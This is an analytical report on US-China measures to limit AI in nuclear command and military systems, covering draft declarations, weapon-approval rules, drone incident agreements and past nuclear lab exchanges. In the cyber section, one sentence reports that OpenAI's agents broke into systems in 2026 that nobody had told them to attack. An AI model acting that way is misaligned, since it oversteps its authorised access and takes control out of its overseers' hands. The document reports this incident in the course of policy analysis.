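Suppose a program examines 1,000 suspicious signals from each of two regions. Ten are real missile tests in the first region, and 100 in the second. In both regions, the program catches 90% of the real tests and wrongly flags 1% of the other signals. In the first region it gives nine correct alarms and about ten false ones, so an alarm is right 48% of the time. In the second it gives 90 correct alarms and nine false ones, so an alarm is right 91% of the time. The program has the same error rates in both regions, but its alarms are much less reliable in the first, and engineers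 have to choose whether equal error rates or equally reliable alarms matter more. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every attack alarm will be false, even from a very accurate program.

Fishberg suggests extending the taboo on nuclear weapons to AI that nobody can formally verify. Applied to all of NC3, this would probably be too broad because it could rule out a program that only translates foreign news for analysts. It makes more sense for software that can raise an alarm or affect a launch order. Even then, a claim that the software was formally verified would mean little to Beijing unless Washington said what its engineers had proved and under which assumptions, and some of those assumptions would be secret.

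### Three ways to go further

The governments could agree on a list of functions they will never automate. The list could reasonably include authorising a launch, declaring an alarm to be a real attack, and changing a weapon's target after a leader has given the order. The last two go beyond the Lima sentence, and neither government would have to describe its equipment to agree to any of the three.

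Such a list should name functions rather than technologies. Fishberg points out that American law defines AI broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to data. A ban on "AI in early warning" might therefore outlaw filters that both countries have used for years, or let each country decide for itself which programs count.

Omissions from the list would reveal information. If China rejected the entry on declaring an attack, American analysts would wonder whether it planned to automate that step, although Beijing might only be keeping its options open. Each side could propose entries in private, and the negotiators could publish only those both accept.

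They would also have to decide whether to allow software that can stop a launch but not start one. A program that blocks orders carrying a faulty code makes an accident less likely. But nuclear forces need their weapons to work when a leader gives a valid order, and generals would worry that an enemy could trigger the block. Leaving such software out of the first list would be simpler.

The United States and China could exchange assurance standards, the rules that software must meet before it enters a nuclear system. For example, a standard might require independent testers or retesting after every change. The US Air Force already publishes a manual on the safety of nuclear weapon software, so an American delegation could share it at almost no risk and ask for a Chinese equivalent. The exchange would show which failures each side's engineers look for and give the two delegations a common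 vocabulary.

A standard doesn't show that anyone follows it. Detailed advice on meeting a standard could also make Chinese nuclear forces more effective, so American officials should be careful about going beyond published documents. But a false alarm in China could kill Americans, so the United States benefits if Chinese warning software is reliable. The case for sharing is strongest for methods that prevent false alarms and weakest for methods that help weapons survive an attack or reach their targets.

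A promise not to attack the other side's NC3 by cyber means would reveal even less, because it concerns behaviour. It could also do more good in a crisis. Spies and saboteurs often break into a network in the same way, so a country that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system can't easily tell whether the intruder is only spying or is preparing to shut the system down. Its leaders may feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose control of them.

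Nuclear and conventional forces share some networks. In a war over Taiwan, either side might want to disrupt a network that directs ships and aircraft but also carries nuclear orders. A list of protected networks would make clear which ones to avoid, but it would also show the other side what to target. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered spy satellites without naming any. Washington and Beijing could similarly promise not to disrupt each other's ability to detect a nuclear attack or control nuclear weapons, without listing the networks involved.

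Past promises to limit hacking have a discouraging record. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain. American officials thought such theft fell for a while, but by 2018 they were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A breach in a nuclear network would be harder to discuss, because the victim would have to admit that someone had got in. Both countries' intelligence agencies would also resist a ban on spying, so a promise that covers only disruption is more likely to win approval. The two countries would still have the problem of telling spying from sabotage.

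The United States might give up more than China by making the promise. China has a smaller force, so losing control of a few missiles would matter more to it, and American planners may value being able to disrupt Chinese command in a war. But that ability may do the United States more harm than good if it makes Beijing more likely to launch on a doubtful warning. The promise should also cover attacks by each government's own AI agents, since OpenAI's agents broke into systems in 2026 that nobody had told them to attack.

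The list is the best of the three proposals to start with because it builds on wording that both leaders have already accepted. The exchange of published standards could begin at the same time with little risk. The cyber promise could matter most but is the least likely to last, so it shouldn't hold up the other two.

### One declaration in three drafts

If the two governments declared that AI can't launch a nuclear weapon by mistake, they would fill a gap in the Lima sentence, which covers the decision but not the transmission of the order. These are invented drafts of roughly the same declaration at the levels of policy, procedure and test method.

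| Draft | What it reassures about | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** "No AI system can create or send an order to use nuclear weapons." | There is no automatic launch system, and none is meant to take over if the leaders die. | Very little, though an enemy no longer has to fear an automatic response. |
| **Procedure:** "Two officers check every order by hand, on equipment that receives no data from an AI system." | A fault in AI software would have to get past two people and a separate machine. | The order depends on two people and takes time to check, so an attacker may try to delay or kill them. |
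| **Test method:** "Each March, a separate team tries to send a false order from the AI planning network to the launch network, starting with the maintenance links." | Engineers take the danger seriously and look for ways in which the separation could fail. | Maintenance links may connect the two networks, engineers worry about them, and unusual traffic in March may go unnoticed. |

The policy draft would commit the United States to almost nothing new, since its 2022 policy already promises a human in the loop when officers carry out a president's decision. China would reveal more by adopting it, because it has said who gives launch orders but not whether a machine could ever issue one. A sceptical reader would still regard the draft as a promise without evidence behind it.

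The procedure draft is more convincing, but how much it reveals depends on what the other side already knows. The United States has long said publicly that two officers must act together to launch its land-based missiles, so confirming a two-person check there would reveal little. The claim about separate equipment is more sensitive because it describes part of how the system is built.

The test-method draft is the most convincing and the most dangerous, but most of the danger comes from the month and the maintenance links, which do little to reassure. Without them, it could read, "Each year a separate team tests whether an AI system could send a false order." Beijing would still learn that someone is looking for the failure, and an attacker would have much less to work with. Washington could offer this version with the policy draft and save the procedure draft in case Beijing asks how the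 separation works.

Officials would have to check that each of these statements is true before offering it. If planning software already fills in part of a launch message, a commander could reasonably say that the software helps to "create" the order. The drafters would then have to limit the promise to saying that no AI system can authorise or send a launch order. They should settle that wording with Strategic Command before the Treasury delegation shows the Chinese a draft, because withdrawing a sentence afterwards would reveal that something in it was untrue.

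## What can be said about other military AI

The two governments have no written agreement with each other on military AI outside nuclear command. The existing material consists of a remark Bessent made on television, a short international statement both governments endorsed in 2023, general principles each published on its own, and a few proposals from people outside government.

### What Bessent said and what China published

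Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding to the American channel CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met. The Straits Times quotes three versions from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

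These commitments differ. The first would cover a drone's choice of a single target, although its wording is odd because the machine makes the decision and the human is only involved. The last would allow a general to send out a thousand drones that then choose their own targets, because a human launched the operation.

China's readout supports none of the three directly. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), which gives the official English text, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". In that sentence Xi doesn't mention weapons or armed forces, and he describes what the countries should do, not what they have agreed to do. He had said nearly the same about AI development in general at the White House in September, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree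 To Slow Down AI?* The November sentence is therefore poor evidence that China accepted a new military commitment. Beijing is not known to have contradicted Bessent either, but a government can easily leave a friendly remark uncorrected when it has no consequences.

VOA established that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on the same day as Bessent's interview, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. When NBC asked him what minimal guardrails would involve, he replied that he and Xi hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the summit,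 neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Almost every important word in Bessent's account could have a narrow or a broad meaning.

| Term | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| SI | Systems far more capable than people | Any AI, including the program that recognises targets in a small drone |
| Major | An attack on another country's forces | Any use of force, or a break-in to a power grid |
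| Military operation | A campaign planned at headquarters | A single shot, a cyber attack or the jamming of a satellite |
| Launched | The order to begin | Every later attack in the same operation |
| Involved | Someone pressed the start button | Someone judged each target and had time to refuse |

China's foreign ministry has said that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The statement was a courtesy about wording and doesn't specify which systems the phrase covers.

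On the narrow readings, the understanding would forbid almost nothing that either country is known to be planning. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could comply by having officers start each operation. Kitsch Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The narrow readings would allow this too, because a human would still be involved.

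Bessent also had limited authority to make the commitment. Mint describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, but he can't command the armed forces. Until the Pentagon and China's Central Military Commission put the understanding in writing, officials should treat it as a subject the two leaders are willing to discuss.

### Approving weapons and commanding them

The United States has published its procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every shot, although people often think it does.

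The US directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most of them twice, before development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will work against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Some weapons are exempt from review, such as supervised systems that defend ships against sudden missile salvos. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

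The directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI published part of a Pentagon contract that cited it. But it is a departmental policy, so the defence secretary can change it, though Congress requires the Pentagon to report any changes. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to remove internal barriers to adopting AI. An official should confirm that the 2023 text still applies before reading it to a Chinese delegation.

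China has published no comparable procedure. Its main text on military AI is a position paper it submitted in December 2021 to a conference in Geneva on conventional weapons. In it, China says that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that humans must be able to stop them at any time. China also says that humans bear the final responsibility, calls for operator training, and urges major countries not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It takes the same general position in its 2025 white paper on arms control. In neither document does China say which PLA office approves an autonomous weapon or what the office checks.

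The Chinese principle on stopping a weapon is stricter than anything in the American directive or in Bessent's account of Shenzhen. It is also hard to reconcile with some of China's own equipment. In September 2025 the PLA paraded large underwater drones through Beijing. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a commander often can't contact such a craft, let alone stop it at any time. The United States could usefully ask how the 2021 principle applies to a weapon that is out of contact. China could answer with a policy, such as a rule that the craft may not attack until it has surfaced for orders, without describing the craft.

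The two countries are closer on the duties of commanders. In the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and revised that November, states promise to:

- have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses
- train personnel to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too much
- keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly

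More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration, which isn't legally binding, by the end of 2024. China had not, though its own paper addresses many of the same issues. The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn from the declaration, but a drafter should ask the State Department whether it still reflects US policy.

The two countries would reveal least by describing how they approve autonomous weapons. Each could name the office that gives approval, the stages at which it does so and the rank of the person who signs. Listing the approved weapons would be much riskier because it would show what is about to enter service. Sharing the rules of engagement, which tell commanders when they may open fire, would be riskier still. Both armed forces keep most of these rules secret because an enemy who knew them could stop just short of actions that would permit commanders to fire.

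### Testing, and the Marines in the cardboard box

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how engineers spent several days training a military robot to detect approaching people, then challenged a squad of US Marines to reach it unseen. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed up as a fir tree. The robot, which had learned to recognise people walking, detected none of them.

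This was a good test, and it shows why a test method is safer to share than a test result. If the United States told China that it invites soldiers to try to fool its sensors before fielding them, Chinese engineers would learn a sensible practice and little about any particular weapon. If it added that the cardboard box had worked, they would also learn a way to fool the sensor.

The Pentagon already publishes much of how it tests military AI. The directive requires realistic trials and new tests after significant software changes, and a Pentagon manual from December 2024 specifically covers the operational testing of AI systems. These documents don't show how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office by about half, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask who now does that office's work.

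China's 2021 paper calls for better ways to assess the safety of military AI but doesn't describe any. Chinese specialists are more forthcoming. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that their writers worried about unreliable systems, poor data and the difficulty of testing, much as American engineers do. The articles don't show what the PLA does, but they suggest that some Chinese specialists would be willing to discuss methods if their superiors allowed it.

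The main argument against such a conversation is that it would make Chinese weapons work better. This argument is stronger here than for nuclear warning software, because a drone that misses less often is a more effective weapon. The United States has little reason to help with accuracy, and the most to gain from sharing methods that stop a system from attacking when it shouldn't, such as tests of whether a drone can tell a coastguard cutter from a warship or whether it stops when it loses contact.

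### Three summits on military AI

The United States and China could have put much of this in a document that they both signed. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and each summit has produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | United States | China | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 countries |
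| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse | About 60 countries |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 of the 85 countries attending |

The Hague text was a brief call to action with little to object to. The Seoul text was more specific and called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China turned it down but two months later accepted the narrower sentence on nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. China may have disliked the broader wording, or preferred to make the concession directly to Washington and get the credit for it.

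According to Reuters, the text from A Coruña affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, thorough testing and training. It also encouraged countries to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. That is nearly a list of what the United States and China could safely tell each other, but neither joined. The American refusal fits the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI, also seen in its votes at the United Nations. China's reasons are less clear.

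The summits' record suggests that a large conference is now a poor place to seek a joint commitment. It is weaker evidence of objections to the content, because a government that refuses to sign a text in front of 85 countries might still answer a question about it in private. An American negotiator could offer Beijing the A Coruña text's sentences on oversight and testing without mentioning their source.

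### One word for safety and security

The United States and China define "autonomous weapon" differently. In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, China said such a weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It must also kill indiscriminately and be able to learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

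Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield, finds a radar station and attacks it without human approval, but its operator can call it back. This is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and it would normally need a senior review. China's definition excludes it because a person could have stopped it, so China could agree to ban autonomous weapons and keep every drone of this kind. Almost no army would want a weapon that met all of China's conditions, so armies would give up very little under a ban based on them.

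Translation also causes confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers). In the embassy's English text of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, he asked the two countries to prevent the "security risks" of AI. In the version carried by Global Times, he asked them to guard against its "safety risks". An American who read the first version would expect talks about hackers and spies, while one who read the second would expect talks about malfunctions.

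The Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has worked on this problem. It began in October 2019. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese group, and John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American one. Other members have included former officials, retired officers, scholars and technical experts. In a joint essay, *Together, the U.S. and China Can Reduce the Risks From AI* (2020), Fu and Allen described their early discussions and urged the two governments to talk about limits, for instance on what AI weapons may target. In 2024 the dialogue published a glossary of AI terms.

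A glossary reveals almost nothing secret and can save official negotiators weeks. It can also help identify real disagreements, because if two groups of experts cannot agree on a definition after several meetings, their governments probably disagree about more than translation.

But secrecy limited what participants could discuss. Former officials are still bound by secrecy rules, and the Chinese members work under laws on state secrets and espionage. Participants could talk through an imaginary collision between two drones, but not the instructions that real drones carry or how often they fail. Neither government is known to have adopted the glossary. The meetings may have helped prepare officials for the Lima sentence, which came five years after the dialogue began, but that would be difficult to prove.

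Washington could ask Beijing to officially adopt a few of the terms. "Human control", "autonomous weapon" and "AI incident" would be the most useful, because both governments already use these or similar terms in public.

### Rules for encounters between drones

Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a longer list of confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 American directive, and Horowitz later worked on its 2023 revision at the Pentagon. They support several of the exchanges already described, including talks between the armed forces and more openness about testing. They also propose strict human control of nuclear launches and a ban on uncrewed craft that carry nuclear weapons.

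Their most original proposal is an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft. The two armed forces already have rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea or in the air, but those rules assume that someone on the other side can see a signal, understand it and worry about being blamed. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller. The drone's remote crew brought it down in the sea. If an armed drone had lost its radio link in the same situation, its software would have had to decide whether the fighter was attacking, and the pilot and crew could not have explained anything to each other.

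Under the proposed agreement, governments would decide in advance how autonomous craft should behave near each other. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest keeping these craft out of certain areas and marking them so that other captains know no human is watching from the bridge.

Marking a vessel as uncrewed could prevent misunderstanding, but it could also invite interference, because seizing a vessel with sailors aboard is far more dangerous. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. Areas off-limits to autonomous craft would reveal where a navy won't send them, and would be very hard to draw in the South China Sea, where the two governments disagree about which waters belong to whom.

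A more general objection to the incidents agreement is that if a navy announces how its machines will behave, an enemy can exploit that. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat always turns away when another vessel comes within 400 metres. A captain who knows this can steer it wherever he likes by approaching from the opposite side.

Suppose also that the boat has 100 close encounters a year. If its behaviour is secret, other captains guess wrongly and 2% of the encounters end in a collision, or two a year. If the navy publishes the rule, the rate falls to 0.5%, or one collision every two years, but in 20 encounters each year the rival pushes the boat off its patrol for half a day. Over two years, the navy would lose 20 days of patrol and avoid about three collisions. That is probably worthwhile near a contested island, where one collision could start a crisis.

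The navy also loses less than it seems to by disclosing the distance, because a rival can measure it by approaching the boat a dozen times. The navy can make the boat's behaviour harder to exploit by varying the distance and announcing only that the boat will never come closer than 300 metres of its own accord. Other captains would still know what they need to avoid an accident.

The objection is much stronger when the behaviour involves weapons. Nobody should publish, for example, that a drone fires when a particular kind of radar locks on to it. A rival that knew this could provoke the drone into shooting first, film the result and call it American aggression. It could also stay just short of the trigger while moving into position for a real attack.

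The two governments could instead promise that in peacetime no uncrewed craft will fire unless a person orders it to. This promise wouldn't reveal what would lead either side to fire, and it would define Bessent's phrase about human involvement for the situation where a small accident is most likely. An enemy could still exploit the promise by jamming a craft's radio link, so that no one could order it to fire, and then seizing it. The navy would lose the craft and perhaps the secrets inside it, but no crew.

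A surprise attack is the harder case because it begins in peacetime, when the promise would keep the drones from firing back on their own and leave a fleet that relied on them vulnerable. The promise should therefore exempt the defence of crewed ships against incoming missiles. Automatic guns on both countries' warships already provide this defence, and the American directive treats it separately for the same reason.

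## How the two countries' nuclear laboratories shared safety knowledge

American and Chinese nuclear scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in the 1970s, and in the 1990s they worked together on protecting plutonium and uranium from theft. This cooperation is the closest precedent for sharing safety knowledge about AI, but much of it went wrong for reasons unrelated to what the scientists told each other.

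The fullest account of the exchange is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He has a stake in defending the exchange because he helped set it up and politicians later accused his laboratory of losing secrets to China.

### Rocks from the test site

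In July 1978 Los Alamos showed 12 Chinese scientists its unclassified research. One of them, the physicist Yang Fujia, gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people knew at the time that he also had close ties to China's nuclear weapons programme. Over the next 16 years he repeatedly put the programme's scientists in touch with Los Alamos.

In 1982 Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, making him the first Westerner to go there. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse, since the type of ground affects how strongly a distant instrument registers an explosion. Five more Americans, including three who worked with American intelligence, visited in 1990. When Chinese weapons officials asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the US Energy Department refused.

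The United States seems to have gained more from these visits than China did, though Hecker thinks the Chinese scientists mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories recruit people, run experiments and check computer models. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. Hecker presents this as evidence of Chinese ability, against the common American view that China succeeded by stealing. It is also a drawback of the exchange, and a classification review wouldn't have prevented it, because how to run a good laboratory isn't secret.

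### The lock that Washington would not share

Agnew's hosts at Lop Nur also asked him to take a request to Washington for help with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that stop people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority.

The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) in the early 1960s, when it kept many weapons at bases in allied countries and worried that someone might seize one. To arm a weapon, its crew must enter a code that they receive only with a valid order. If the code has four digits, a thief who tries one combination every ten seconds can try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. If the lock disables the weapon after five wrong attempts, the thief's chance of success is 1 in 2,000.

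A thief might also try to wire around the lock, so engineers put later PALs deep inside the weapon, where they are much harder to bypass. This placement makes them harder to discuss with foreigners too, because explaining where the lock sits and what it interrupts reveals part of how the weapon works.

The Energy Department turned China down, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument looks weak, because the treaty mainly forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China is a nuclear power under its terms. American secrecy law was probably a bigger obstacle, since details of the locks can be Restricted Data.

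A better reason to hesitate was that a government confident in its locks may be more willing to keep warheads on missiles and spread them among more units, which lets it attack faster. Good locks would have removed one reason for China to store its warheads apart from their missiles. The recipient also has a reason for caution, because a lock designed by a rival might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

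But an unauthorised Chinese launch could kill Americans, and a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate. Refusing to share PALs may also not have kept China from getting them. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might have helped China with them.

### Counting plutonium

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American scientists helped Russian laboratories guard their plutonium and uranium. Hecker went to China in March 1994 to see whether its laboratories had similar problems. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found that safety and security practices were lax or missing.

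He and his colleagues also concluded that Chinese warheads depended on careful handling, because they lacked some of the safety features built into American ones. For example, they apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at any single point.

In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to establish scientific contacts with China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Nancy Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory.

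Yang had advised Hecker that if he came as a scientist, he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs Chinese warheads. If he came as an official, he would have to go through the defence commission in Beijing. Yang wrote that there should be "no mixing" of the two roles. Chinese rules are much tighter now, but before adding an official to a delegation of experts, it is still worth asking whether this changes who in Beijing must approve the meeting.

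The CAEP's scientists wanted to work on basic physics, such as shock waves, and on warhead safety. Hecker recommended both, but the State Department limited the first exchanges to nuclear safeguards and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials from six American agencies oversaw the scientists' work.

Much of the work was on material accounting, which means checking the nuclear material a site holds against its records. Suppose a store starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should then hold 210 kg. If an inspector finds 206 kg, the missing 4 kg could be enough for a bomb. But if the instruments are accurate only to within 5%, or about 10 kg, the gap may just be a measurement error. If they are accurate to within 1%, or about 2 kg, the gap should be investigated as a possible theft. American laboratories had developed instruments that could measure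 nuclear material without opening its container.

These methods help a country guard its plutonium but do almost nothing to improve its warheads. The figures for a Chinese plutonium store would be sensitive because they would help outsiders estimate how many warheads China could build, but the Americans could teach the methods without seeing those figures.

Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at the same civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine the separate technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material.

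Hecker says that the restrictions ended the close ties Los Alamos had built with the Chinese weapons scientists, who were the people to talk to about unsafe warheads. But even those scientists had kept a good deal secret. China tested a nuclear weapon at Lop Nur on 7 October 1994, during the week that Hecker's delegation was visiting the CAEP, and he didn't know about it at the time.

### A scandal that began with satellites

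In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. One company, Loral, had sent China, without a licence, the findings of its review of a rocket crash. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles.

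The committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In March of that year the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, a charge Hecker considers far too mild for what Lee did.

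A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained American secrets by spying. The panel thought the information had probably sped up Chinese weapons development, but that China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts with China, because these contacts might be valuable for safety and for command and control.

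Nobody has shown that any secrets leaked through the exchange. The Cox Report suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without proper control. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a rebuttal in the Energy Department's research archive, says that elaborate controls applied from the beginning. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop, so the W88 information can't have come from the workshops. The earlier visits are harder to rule out as a source.

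The exchange ended anyway. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories.

In late 2003 the two countries tried to restart the laboratory exchange. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons development, wanted a letter from the Energy Department stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the department's nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". The Obama administration wouldn't put the two statements in writing either.

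Hecker learned from Chinese colleagues why Qian cared so much about the wording. Many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and the founders of the weapons programme found that even friends and relatives thought they had relied on stolen designs. An American admission that both sides had benefited would have helped restore the founders' reputations.

The controls of the 1990s may well have protected the secrets, but they didn't protect the programme. Governments that start an exchange on AI could make this kind of dispute less likely by writing a short joint record after each meeting of what each side offered and gained, while both are still willing to say so. American officials should also tell Congress in advance which topics they will discuss and who checks the material.

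The political risk remains. Hecker compares the Cox Report to *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report that accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. If someone steals the design of a frontier model, critics will probably blame any AI safety exchanges under way at the time, even if they had nothing to do with the theft.

### What survived

Within a few years, cooperation recovered on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, because Chinese civilian institutes could do this work without the weapons laboratory. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Security between the United States and China* (Pregenzer, 2011) reviews later activities under an agreement on peaceful nuclear technology, which was separate from the arms control exchange of the 1990s. These activities included a second demonstration of security equipment in 2005 and work on Chinese regulations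 and inspections, according to Pacific Forum.

The two sides were also able to discuss nuclear terrorism, though Chinese experts at first told Hecker that it wasn't a problem in China. They changed their minds only after several visits. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues. They probably kept returning to this subject because neither government loses anything if the other's plutonium is harder to steal.

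Universities offered another way to share safety knowledge. The Stanford political scientist John Lewis kept his contacts in China's nuclear organisations throughout the scandal because he didn't work for the Energy Department. Hecker joined him at Stanford in 2005. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises the university's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, including work on security against terrorism. China had severely restricted its experts' foreign travel after 2013, so Stanford held the workshops at its centre in Beijing.

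The weapons laboratories never resumed their own exchange. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting it with "less sensitive activities that are identified as mutually beneficial", Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported. China's weapons scientists kept working with Russia's. In 2020 the head of the CAEP wrote to two Russian weapons laboratories about their long and continuing cooperation.

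The most visible result of the American effort is a training centre outside Beijing. The two governments agreed in January 2011 to build it together, and it opened in March 2016 as the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security. A Chinese state agency runs it and trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smugglers.

In July 2026 the centre hosted a two-day Track II dialogue on nuclear security, organised by NTI, an American non-profit, and two Chinese bodies. NTI (2026) says strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject. The experts discussed using AI to detect intruders and manage data, among other things. According to Thorpe (2026), a fellow at NTI, they agreed that nuclear facilities using AI must keep people involved at "all stages", both in deploying it and in making decisions.

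The wording goes further than the Lima sentence on nuclear decisions, but the participants were discussing how to protect facilities and material, not how to command weapons. "All stages" also can't be taken quite literally, because a program that searches camera footage for intruders is useful only if it discards most of the footage before a guard sees any of it. The agreement is best used as a starting point for official wording that specifies the stages.

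### Simple ideas and complicated devices

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why the United States shared some nuclear safety technologies and not others. He argues that a simple technology can spread as a general idea. For example, engineers who hear that a weapon can have a coded lock may be able to build such a lock themselves.

For a complicated technology, engineers need more than that. They have to know how to fit the device into a particular warhead, what went wrong in earlier versions and which tests to rely on. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside someone who already has it. Specialists from the two countries would need long, close contact, and would probably reveal something about their weapons in the process. Ding thinks governments will accept that risk only if the specialists have built enough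 trust.

Ding compares four cases in which the United States was the possible donor.

| Possible recipient | Technology | Contact between specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Early PALs, fairly simple | Very little | The United States passed on the general idea |
| Russia, from the mid-1990s | Complicated safety and security systems | Close | Extensive sharing |
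| China, 1990s | Complicated safety and security systems | Limited, then broken off | No transfer of warhead safety technology |
| Pakistan, around 2000 | Complicated safety and security systems | Very limited | General security help, but no PALs |

The Soviet case shows that a simple idea can be shared with little contact. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described PALs in a public speech in Michigan. Any Soviet official could read it, and neither side had to show the other a warhead. In the other three cases the technology was complicated, so sharing it depended on how closely the specialists had worked together. Only the Russians had worked with American weapons scientists long enough to learn much.

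Other differences between Russia and China could also explain the outcomes. Washington feared that Russia might lose control of its weapons, and Russian laboratories badly needed money. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China but didn't find it. Russia was also more of an equal to the United States. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had conducted only 45 or 46, so China stood to learn more from anything an American let slip.

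Trust between specialists also depends partly on what their governments allow. The Chinese and American weapons scientists were getting on well in 1994, but they drifted apart because Washington restricted what they could work on. American reluctance may therefore be a cause of the weak contact in Ding's China case as well as a result of it.

The request that Agnew brought home in the early 1980s doesn't fit well either. The United States could have given China a general description of a PAL, as it had given the Soviet Union 20 years earlier, but by Hecker's account the Energy Department refused on legal grounds. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence. Ding's distinction is probably a better guide to how much a transfer would reveal than to whether a government will permit it.

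### From plutonium to AI

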